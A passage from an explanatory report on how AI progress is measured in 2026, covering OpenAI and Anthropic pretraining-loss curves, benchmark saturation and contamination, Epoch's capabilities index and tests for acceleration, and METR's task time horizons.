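The gentle part combines two very different periods. Loss dropped by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. It then hardly changed for almost three years. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4 and concludes that OpenAI's progress between them came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models. The main exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3.

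The curve can therefore be read as a steep drop, a long plateau and a second steep drop. It fell from about 0.99 in 2022 to about 0.76 in 2026, an average of roughly 0.06 a year, which is well above METR's earlier rate and well below its later one. How unusual 2026 looks depends partly on whether you treat the plateau as OpenAI's normal pace or as a stall.

### What could have caused it

AI systems may have sped up the research behind pretraining. According to 杨, Pachocki says that AI has begun to contribute ideas for pretraining algorithms, and that an avalanche of advances could come as early as 2027. The best estimate of such an effect comes from METR's eleven-week examination of Anthropic's internal data, described in *Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?* (Zinner, 2026). Most of the METR staff involved thought that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were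 probably getting better at about double the pace of the period from March 2024 to October 2025. They estimated that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up, but were much less sure of this than of the speed-up itself.

Those estimates are for another company and measure success on tasks, not loss. AI assistance may also explain less of the fall's beginning than of its continuation. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, so a model released in February 2026 probably began pretraining by autumn 2025, and the research behind it is older still. The AI systems that could have helped with that research were much weaker than those of late 2026.

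A less dramatic explanation is that OpenAI had a backlog of research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. The company's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied the ordinary human research that had piled up, and then did several larger training runs with computing power it previously couldn't use well. gw does not claim to know this is true, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

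If a backlog of delayed improvements caused the fall in loss, the fall should slow once OpenAI has used them up, whereas AI-assisted research could keep it going or make it steeper. OpenAI's unreleased model has a lower loss than GPT-6.2, so the fall had not stopped by November 2026, but one more model is not enough to tell whether it is slowing.

Part of the break could also come from OpenAI's choice of test text. The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that the text is code, and that recent models have had more training on code. If a developer trains a model on more code, its loss on code will fall faster than its loss on other text, and a chart based only on code will overstate the general improvement.

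Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some evidence against this objection. He measured the losses of 19 models whose weights anyone can download on web text, on code and on a miscellaneous mixture. The three sets of losses correlated strongly, and his conclusions about progress hardly depended on which one he used. However, he could not run OpenAI's models or test them on OpenAI's code. A model family whose developer had shifted sharply towards code might behave differently.

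Training data can make a large difference. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined each year's publicly known training methods with each year's public text collections, from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 12.0, while better model designs and training methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. They measured ability with ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss on a fixed text does not fairly compare models trained on different data. Their experiments were tiny by commercial standards, with at most 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations per run. If data matters as much at OpenAI's scale, much of the fall in loss in 2026 could come from better data, and some of it from data that merely resembles the test text.

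The remaining objection, which Mowshowitz reports, is that the chart may not correct for a change in tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer divides the same text into fewer, longer tokens, each token carries more information and is harder to predict, so a model can have a higher loss per token even if it predicts the whole text equally well.

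Suppose the old tokenizer split a text into 1,000 tokens and the new one splits it into 950. GPT-4, with a loss of 0.91 per token, would have a total penalty of 910. A later model with a loss of 0.904 per token would have a total penalty of about 859. The chart would show an improvement of less than 1%, although the total penalty had fallen by almost 6%. Without a correction, such a change would hide progress around 2024 and make the plateau look flatter than it was. It could exaggerate the contrast with 2026, but it could not cause a fall in loss that began two years after the change.

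OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out sample is small, and Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but unlikely.

### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's figures allow a partial check, since they come from different models and a different test text. Kaplan published them on 4 December 2026. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports that the curve runs from Claude 1, released in 2023, to three models from August, September and November 2026 that Anthropic had not released. The November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors. It also scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, on the company's index of general ability.

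Each company measured loss on its own code, so only the slopes of the two curves are comparable, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains. Even that comparison is rough, because the lowest achievable loss may differ between the two sets of code, and a fall of 0.05 need not represent the same improvement on both.

In an update to its November analysis, METR wrote that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, METR thinks the difference may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. This pattern would fit OpenAI catching up after a stall, though AI-assisted research could also have helped both companies. It also makes it less likely that a measurement error at OpenAI explains the whole change.

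More computation could also explain a lower loss, but Anthropic appears to have used less of it than many people assumed. 机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, said in December that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each to train, and many took far fewer. These included models that were the most capable in the world when released. 10²⁶ operations is about 170 times what DeepMind used to train Chinchilla in 2022, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. McCandlish gave only an upper limit, so his figure doesn't measure how much of Anthropic's improvement came from better methods and data, but it suggests that they contributed a good deal.

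### Why combined scores did not break as well

Two combined measures of models' test results show no sudden jump in the pace of improvement in early 2026. One might expect such a jump if base models had suddenly begun to improve several times faster. The first measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), is a single score per model that the research organisation Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. The second is the METR Capability Index (MCI), which METR used in its November review of model capabilities, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026).

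In a note of 5 December, three METR researchers suggested a reason. According to Techkoll, they say models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for example by reasoning at length before answering. Getting better at this can raise benchmark scores even when the base model's loss hardly changes. Both indices allow long outputs, so they reflect this skill as well as the quality of the base model. The researchers think the balance between the two has shifted over time in OpenAI's models.

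The shift could hide a break. Suppose an index rises by 16 points in each of two years. In the first year, better use of long outputs contributes 15 points and better pretraining contributes 1. In the second year, each contributes 8. The index rises in a straight line even though pretraining's contribution has grown eightfold.

This fits what happened during the plateau. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), GPT-4 (March 2023) scores 126 and GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) scores 162, yet OpenAI's loss barely moved for most of the time between them. In late 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) that OpenAI's ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. That was more than a year before its loss began to fall faster. Anthropic's ECI scores sped up by about the same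 factor in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suspects that this was the same shift to large-scale reinforcement learning, made later by Anthropic.

The explanation's weak point is that it works only if gains from long outputs slowed at about the time that pretraining sped up, and by roughly the right amount to keep the total steady. That could have happened, since the first move to reasoning models brought a large gain that a company can make only once. METR offers the explanation as a hypothesis, in a type of note that gets less review than its research reports.

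### What loss is good for and what it misses

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, which a developer can use, for instance, to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that loss has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Loss can continue to fall after benchmarks saturate, until it approaches its floor. It also does not depend on the harness or on inference compute.

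That independence is also its main weakness. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index. These are the figures that oaoage gives for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, scores 15.5 points higher. o3 scores 6.5 points higher than o1 with almost the same loss. Lorica attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower.

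Anthropic's models show the same thing on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same loss, but their AECI scores are 130, 133 and 140. According to Techkoll's summary, Kaplan writes that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved ability with almost no change in loss.

The table also contains some evidence that models with lower loss score higher. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are both non-reasoning models, and GPT-4.5 has a loss 0.028 lower and scores 10 points higher. Two models are too few to establish a rule, and their later training may have differed in other ways. Still, loss seems to predict scores better among models with similar later training than between a reasoning model and an ordinary one.

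Kaplan is also concerned that a developer can change the loss without changing the model's abilities much. As oaoage reports, the loss depends on choices about the training set-up and on the format of the test. In an extreme example from Ivanov, a model never produces the letter Z because it gives Z a probability of zero. The negative logarithm of zero is infinite, so a single Z in the test text makes the average loss infinite, however capable the model is. No company would train such a model by accident, but a developer under pressure to report a high loss might find subtler ways to raise it. This matters for proposals to limit AI development by loss, which both companies have discussed, but it matters less when a developer uses the figure for its own research and has no reason to distort it.

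### Progress at a fixed loss in open-weight models

Pairs such as GPT-4o and o1 show that models can improve without a lower loss, but not how fast this usually happens. Ivanov tried to estimate the rate from his 19 open-weight models. All were reasoning models with known base models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and they ranged from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. He tested the base models on text from after their training data ended, so none could have seen it before, and corrected the losses for differences in tokenizers. He then fitted an equation of this form:

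ECI score = a − b × loss + c × release date in years

The constant b measures how much scores rise as loss falls among models released at the same time. The constant c measures how much scores rise each year among models with the same loss. Ivanov estimated c at 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. If two base models had equal losses and the finished reasoning models came out a year apart, the equation would predict a score 6.9 points higher for the later one. The equation accounted for 90% of the variation in the scores.

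Ivanov also calculated how fast the best open-weight reasoning models had improved overall, using the method that Epoch AI applies to the best models of any kind, and got 13.3 points a year. Progress at a fixed loss, at 6.9 points a year, was about half as fast (52%, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%). Changing the method moved the estimate, sometimes considerably, as when Ivanov looked at models from only one company, but 52% stayed within the margin of error each time.

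The 6.9 points include the effect of reinforcement learning and of anything else that improved over those 18 months without affecting the loss, such as better examples in later training or longer reasoning. The effects of loss and release date are also hard to separate, because newer models tend to have lower losses. With 19 models, a few unusual ones could change the relative sizes of b and c.

For closed models, the regression only makes it implausible that abilities would stop growing if pretraining stopped improving. If the result carried over exactly, holding loss constant would at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov says he does not know how likely the result is to carry over exactly, especially if companies could not lower their loss and had to rely on later training and inference compute. They would probably move staff and computing power into those areas, which could make progress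 at a fixed loss faster than in his sample. Progress could also be slower if reinforcement learning hit the kind of ceiling that Khatri and colleagues found in their experiments.

OpenAI's models show how much the rate can vary. GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and o3 in April 2025, and o3's AECI score is 22 points higher at almost the same loss. That is about 24 points a year, more than three times Ivanov's estimate. His sample contains only reasoning models, so it leaves out the gain from introducing reasoning, which is part of the step from GPT-4o to o3.

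## Benchmark scores and the indices built from them

Loss describes base models, but when developers release a finished model, they usually cite benchmark scores as evidence that it is better. A score is easy to read because it is normally the percentage of tasks the model got right. However, it is hard to say how much better a model with 90% is than one with 80%, or whether models are improving faster this year than last.

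### From near zero to saturation

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) traces scores on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), the multiple-choice exam on which Chinchilla beat Gopher. Random guessing earns 25%. When researchers published MMLU in 2020, the older GPT-2 scored 32.4% and the best model, GPT-3, scored 43.9%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, GPT-4o 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. Companies have since stopped reporting MMLU scores.

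The benchmark has little room left to measure improvement. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so even a model that knew every answer would score only about 93.5%. Leading models since 2024 have all scored between 88% and 93%, and Lee notes that differences within such a narrow range could be random noise.

MMLU scores rose only slightly in these years, but the models improved substantially. If the models lost the mark on every faulty question, GPT-4 was 7.1 points short of the highest possible score and GPT-4.1 was 3.3 points short. GPT-4.1 therefore made fewer than half as many real mistakes, although its score was only 3.8 points higher. Someone who plotted only MMLU scores would have seen a gain of more than 42 points in the three years before GPT-4 and very little afterwards, and might have concluded that progress had stalled.

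Researchers respond to saturation by writing harder tests. MMLU's lead author, Dan Hendrycks, helped create Humanity's Last Exam, which appeared in early 2025. The best model at the time scored 13.4%. By April 2026 the best model, Gemini 3.1, had reached 44.7%.

Low scores on a new benchmark partly reflect how its questions were chosen, since some builders discard any question that current models can answer. Suppose a model has an even chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly each time it tries, and the builders discard the ones it gets right. The model scores 0% on the 500 or so that remain, but on a second attempt it would get about half of them right without having improved. The first jump in scores on such a benchmark can therefore exaggerate progress.

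FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of difficult, unpublished mathematics problems, was saturated in less than two years. When it launched in November 2024, the best models solved fewer than 2% of the problems. The writer Benjamin Todd, who was more optimistic about AI progress than most forecasters, predicted a top score of 32% by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September of that year, he reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

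### Contamination and flawed grading

SWE-bench Verified lost its value before models had solved all of it. Its 500 tasks come from real open-source software projects. The model receives a description of a bug or a missing feature and has to change the program's code, and automatic tests check whether the change works. OpenAI released this version in 2024, after programmers had checked the tasks. In February 2026, the company said the benchmark was no longer useful. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, OpenAI's reasons were that models had seen some of the problems during training and that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions.

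Contamination means that a model's training data includes test material. Suppose a model can solve 300 of 500 tasks without having seen the answers, but has memorised the solutions to 100 tasks, including 40 it would otherwise fail. It will score 68% instead of 60%. Contamination can also create a false upward trend. The longer a benchmark has been public, the more copies and discussions of it are on the web, so newer models are more likely to have seen the answers.

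A developer can also train a model on tasks that closely resemble a benchmark's questions without using the questions themselves. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, compare this to coaching a high school student for the SAT. Some of the ability gained this way is real, but the score will overstate how well the model does on less familiar work.

Outsiders can rarely prove either practice. According to the *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's research institute HAI, critics said Meta had used specially tuned versions of Llama 4 to improve its place on a leaderboard and might have trained the model on test data. Meta disputed this. The report also notes that independent testers have sometimes measured lower scores than developers had announced.

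Flawed grading usually lowers scores. For example, a test in SWE-bench Verified might require a new function to have a name that isn't given in the task, and a model that solves the problem but uses another name fails. A model is most likely to pass such a test if it saw the original solution during training, so flawed tests and contamination together can reward memory over skill.

It is unclear how common faulty questions are. Stanford HAI reports invalid-question rates from 2% on a set of MMLU mathematics questions to 42% on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Its chart label suggests that these are shares of the 50 questions a statistical method flagged as most suspicious, in which case the rates for whole benchmarks are probably much lower. The method looks for odd patterns in models' answers. For instance, a question that weak models tend to get right and strong models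 get wrong probably has a wrong answer in the key. Epoch AI has begun to review benchmarks individually, and Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report the results for eight of them. One passed, three were flawed, and four provided too little information to judge.

Even a sound benchmark gives imprecise results. In late 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified and GPT-5.1 about 76.3%, a difference of four or five tasks. Treating the 500 tasks as a sample of the programming problems a model might be given, each score has a margin of error of nearly 4 points either way. The choice of harness can matter far more. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle test with one harness and 99.9% with another.

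### How an index joins many benchmarks

No single benchmark covers both GPT-3 and the models of late 2026 well. A test that GPT-3 could partly solve is far too easy for current models, and a test that is hard for current models would have given GPT-3 a score near zero. An index tries to put all of them on one scale. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes how the organisation combined nearly 40 benchmarks in this way, using a model similar to those of item response theory, a branch of statistics that researchers developed for human exams. Its standard formula is:

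p = σ(a(θ − b))

Here p is the probability that a model answers a question correctly, θ is the model's ability, and b is the question's difficulty on the same scale. The slope a, also called the discrimination, sets how sharply the question separates models just below its difficulty from models just above it. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The ECI treats each benchmark as one question, so p becomes the model's score on that benchmark.

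With a = 1, the formula gives these scores:

| Ability minus difficulty (θ − b) | Expected score |
|---|---|
| −1 | 27% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |
| 4 | 98% |

One unit of added ability raises a score of 50% to 73%, but a score of 95% only to 98%. Both gains multiply the odds of a correct answer (the ratio of right answers to wrong ones) by e, or about 2.7, so the index counts them as equal. If a were 2 instead of 1, one unit would raise a score of 50% to 88%.

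Epoch also adjusts scores for guessing and for ceilings below 100%. It subtracts the guessing rate from the raw score, then divides by the difference between the ceiling and the guessing rate. The next table applies this to MMLU, with a guessing rate of 25% and a ceiling of 93.5%. The last column uses a = 1 and b = 0, so only the differences between its values matter.

| Model | Raw score | Adjusted score | Ability |
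|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 32.4% | 11% | −2.1 |
| GPT-3 | 43.9% | 28% | −1.0 |
| GPT-4 | 86.4% | 90% | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o | 88.7% | 93% | 2.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.2% | 95% | 3.0 |

The step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1 now looks substantial, at about 0.8 units. The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 is 1.1 units, though it raised the raw score three times as much. But this result depends heavily on the highest possible score. If that were 92% instead of 93.5%, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1 would be 1.2 units. Scores close to saturation are a poor measure of how large an improvement was, and an index can't fully correct for that.

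An index can put two benchmarks on the same scale if some models have been tested on both. Suppose Model A scores 88% on an easy benchmark whose difficulty is set at 0, so its ability is about 2. Model B scores 98% on the easy benchmark, which puts its ability at 3.9, and 27% on a hard one, which puts the hard benchmark's difficulty about one unit higher, at 4.9. Model C has been tested only on the hard benchmark and scores 73%, so its ability is 5.9. The index can therefore place Models A and C about four units apart even though they have no test in common. But Model C's estimate depends on Model B's score on the easy benchmark, which is nearly saturated. If Model B had scored 97% there instead of 98%, its ability would be 3.5, and Model C's would be 0.4 units lower, at 5.5.

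Epoch's software estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes at once, choosing the values that best reproduce the known scores. The formula doesn't set the zero point or the size of the unit, so Epoch fixed them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Other models' scores can change when new results are added. In Epoch's data from December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of GPT-5.2, but in its data from September 2026, GPT-5.2 was slightly ahead. Both differences were within the margin of error.

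A single score also doesn't show what a model is good at. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. GPT-6 Astra scores 170 on an index built only from mathematics benchmarks, but 164 on one built from software benchmarks, where Fable 5.1 leads with 167. Which model ranks first overall therefore depends on how many benchmarks of each kind the index contains.

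Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, rates models with essentially the same formula. The difference between two ratings gives the chance that one model beats the other. In March 2026, according to Stanford HAI, Anthropic's best model had 1,503 points and OpenAI's had 1,481. A lead of 22 points means voters would prefer Anthropic's answer about 53% of the time. Developers can distort Arena ratings by tuning models to the kinds of questions and answers that appear there.

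### Epoch's tests for acceleration

Researchers can use an index covering several years to test whether progress has sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) examined four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning programs for unusual problems. The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas, y is the measure, t is time in years, and the other letters are constants estimated from the data.

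| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt | Steady progress |
| Reasoning split | Two separate straight lines | Reasoning models and other models each progress steadily, at their own rates |
| Line with at most one bend | Straight segments that meet | One change of speed |
| Logarithmic acceleration | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Speed rises by the same amount each year |
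| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Steadily rising speed |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Speed rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | The measure becomes infinite at time t₀ |

A flexible curve can fit past data well and still forecast badly, so the researchers judged the curves by how well they predicted data left out of the fit. For the ECI, they first fitted each curve to the scores of models released up to June 2024 and used it to predict later scores. They then added the next data point, refitted the curves and repeated the process. The main criterion, chosen in advance, was the average error over the following six months.

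On three of the four measures, progress had clearly sped up, and the reasoning split predicted best. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The result held when the researchers selected the data in different ways, for example by using only the main numbered releases of three large companies. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, however, so Epoch AI could not determine an exact growth rate. The test shows that two lines describe the period well, but the researchers already knew when reasoning models had appeared, and nobody could have drawn the second line in early 2024.

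"Reasoning models" is also shorthand for several changes that came within a few months of each other. Developers began to use much more reinforcement learning and more inference compute, and models began to write out their reasoning. We can't tell from the timing of the acceleration which of these changes mattered most.

An earlier analysis by Epoch AI, using data up to December 2025, fitted a line with a single bend to the best ECI score over time. The score rose by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, though the ratio between the two rates could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.1. The bend comes five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, in September 2024. This seems to count against them as the cause, but the fitted line could only change slope, not jump. If the models brought a sudden gain, the fitting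 method may have moved the bend earlier to accommodate it.

The current estimate, based on data from 1 September 2026, is 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the models before them. At 14 points a year, the best models gain the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 about every 17 months. The trend line fitted in September predicted about 167 for late October (90% prediction interval 164 to 173). At that time, Mantell and Stewart put Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 at 166, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra ahead of them. The rate has therefore been roughly constant since the first reasoning models.

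### Why the gains may be limited to verifiable tasks

The three measures on which progress sped up consist largely of mathematics and programming tasks. Developers have worked hard on both subjects, and most of the tasks have answers that can be checked, so they suit reinforcement learning. A good research plan is much harder to reward because its quality may be unclear for a year. Epoch AI therefore warns that the acceleration may not extend to tasks that are harder to check.

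The fourth measure, WeirdML, supports this only in part. It showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. A computer can check WeirdML's results too, by measuring the accuracy of the model's programs, so verifiable results are evidently not enough to produce acceleration. Epoch AI suggests the test's unusual restrictions as the reason. Models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. The data may also be too limited to reveal a change of pace, because WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

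Epoch's tests on its own work show that models with high benchmark scores can still fall well short of competence at a job. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. Hong and colleagues report that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the marks on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in a later round none of six models met the employee standard, although two of them had the highest ECI scores.

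These results measure how able models are, not how fast they are improving. Models could be improving at such work as quickly as at mathematics, but from a lower starting point. To find out, Epoch would need results on the same tasks from several generations of models, including some from before 2024. Few benchmarks cover so long a period, and most of those that do test mathematics or code.

### The objection that the scale has no meaningful units

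Saying that progress is twice as fast requires a scale on which every unit represents the same amount of improvement. Thermometers have such a scale, since going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase as going from 20 to 30. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI ability has one. A model that scores higher than another is probably better, but the scores do not show how much better.

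The logistic function sets the size of the steps on the ECI. As the first table shows, it makes a gain from 50% to 73% equal to a gain from 95% to 98%. Epoch and its collaborators also tried a straight line, cut off at 0% and 100%, which would make the first gain about eight times as large as the second. The straight line explained 86.8% of the variation in benchmark scores and the logistic curve explained 86.4%, so the data hardly favour one scale over the other.

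The invented example in the table shows how this can affect a claim about speed. In one row, an index rises from 120 to 126 in one year and from 126 to 140 in the next. The other two rows convert the same results to different scales that keep every model in the same order.

| Scale | Start | After one year | After two years | Second year's gain compared with the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The index itself | 120 | 126 | 140 | 2.3 times as large |
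| A scale that doubles with every 10 index points | 1.00 | 1.52 | 4.00 | 4.8 times as large |
| The natural logarithm of (index − 115.5) | 1.50 | 2.35 | 3.20 | The same |

People's impressions don't settle which scale is right. When Epoch and its collaborators first built the index, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large on it as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, though many people had found the earlier step more impressive. The researchers suggested that the many models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the later step less noticeable, or that there was too little data on early models. Lewis thinks the comparison simply reflects the assumptions behind the index.

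The best reply is that a smooth change of scale cannot remove a sudden break. In the example, suppose the index rose steadily at 6 points a year and then suddenly began rising at 14. On the logarithmic scale, the two years' total gains are equal, but progress slows during the first year and then abruptly becomes 2.3 times as fast. The pace jumps by the same factor on the doubling scale. Any smooth change of scale stretches the gains just before and just after the break by the same amount, so their ratio stays the same. If the introduction of reasoning models caused a sharp change of pace, that change does not depend on the units.

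This reply is weaker if the change was gradual. The smoothly accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the reasoning split, and a different scale could straighten a smooth curve. Lewis also points out that the benchmarks changed at about the same time as the models, which the reply does not address. Many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared from 2024 onwards, and reasoning models are strongest in these subjects. Adding such tests shifts the index towards what the new models do best, which can make their overall improvement look faster than it was. Benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of earlier ones, which fits this explanation.

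By the same argument, the three measures that showed acceleration may not be independent evidence of it. The mathematics index also relies mostly on newer tests, and METR's measure combines easier and harder sets of tasks. WeirdML, a single benchmark, showed no acceleration. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive. The newer benchmarks may have steeper slopes only because most of the models tested are recent and older tests barely distinguish between them. A fixed set of varied questions, given to models from every year since 2022, would be a better test than any index whose contents keep changing.

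Some comparisons avoid the problem of units by measuring time. Mantell and Stewart report that on cybersecurity, the best open-weight model scores about the same as the top closed models of six to seven months earlier. Any scale that keeps the models in the same order gives the same gap in months. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) notes that GPT-4 led the ECI for roughly a year and that no model has led for as long since. Such comparisons still depend on when companies choose to release models. A company that released one large improvement as a hundred small upgrades would produce a hundred short leads without making any more progress.

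## The length of task a model can complete

The Epoch Capabilities Index has no natural unit, so it is hard to say what a gain of ten points would let a model do. METR avoids this problem with the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human and usually set at a predicted success rate of 50%. GPT-4 had a time horizon of about four minutes in 2023, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of about twelve hours in early 2026.

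### How METR estimates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method. METR first collects tasks with a clear goal and an automatic check, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In early 2026 it had 228 tasks, which take a person anywhere from about a second to more than 20 hours.

METR then pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions as the models, and times them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. For two successful attempts, this is the square root of the product of their times, so times of 2 and 8 hours give a length of 4 hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that METR had no valid times for 29% of the tasks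 and used an expert's estimate instead.

Next, the model attempts each task in a harness, typically six to eight times. A program marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and METR's staff review any that look like cheating. METR then fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the length of the task, and σ is the logistic function, which the ECI also uses. METR estimates h and β separately for each model. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 80% and solving for t gives the 80% time horizon:

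80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Suppose h is 12 hours and β is 0.6. Then 1/β is 1.67, (1/4)^1.67 is about 0.099, and the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours. These values are close to METR's estimates for Opus 4.6. A model with the same h but a β of 1 would have an 80% horizon of 3 hours.

| Task length | Chance of success, β = 0.6 | Chance of success, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% | 98% |
| 1.2 hours | 80% | 91% |
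| 3 hours | 70% | 80% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 48 hours | 30% | 20% |

The two models have the same headline figure, but an employer who needs reliable work on short tasks would prefer the second. For the first model, the formula gives a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds. METR does not report 99% horizons because measuring them accurately would require many more short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

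### What the hours mean

A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, using the time a person would need for them. It does not measure how long the model can work unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model with a 12-hour horizon might therefore finish a task that takes a person 12 hours in two or three. Another model might run all night and still fail at a task that a person could do in one hour.

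A developer also can't lengthen a model's time horizon by giving it many short tasks. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could divide them up. A typical long task is more like repairing a complex program in which each fix exposes another fault.

A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may still succeed every time on some of them and fail every time on others. When METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, it looked at the model's results on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so retrying a failed task would often not have helped.

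The human times come from people who are new to the project. METR compares its two-hour tasks with what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who has worked on the same program for years might need far less time, so an eight-hour horizon does not equal a day of that person's work.

Horizons also vary with the kind of work. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. METR's tasks are unusually tidy, with complete instructions and automatic scoring. In the original study, models did worse on messier tasks, and in later work they did much worse when METR judged the whole result instead of scoring it automatically.

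This makes it risky to apply METR's figures to ordinary jobs. OpenAI has reported that its models do worse on work set by its employees than on METR's original tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that the 80%-success horizon extrapolated from METR's chart is 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured internally. The extrapolation relies on ECI scores, so some of that gap may come from converting those scores to horizons rather than from the messiness of real work.

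### How fast the horizon has grown

The first version of the chart appeared in March 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of around 50 minutes. The best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31.

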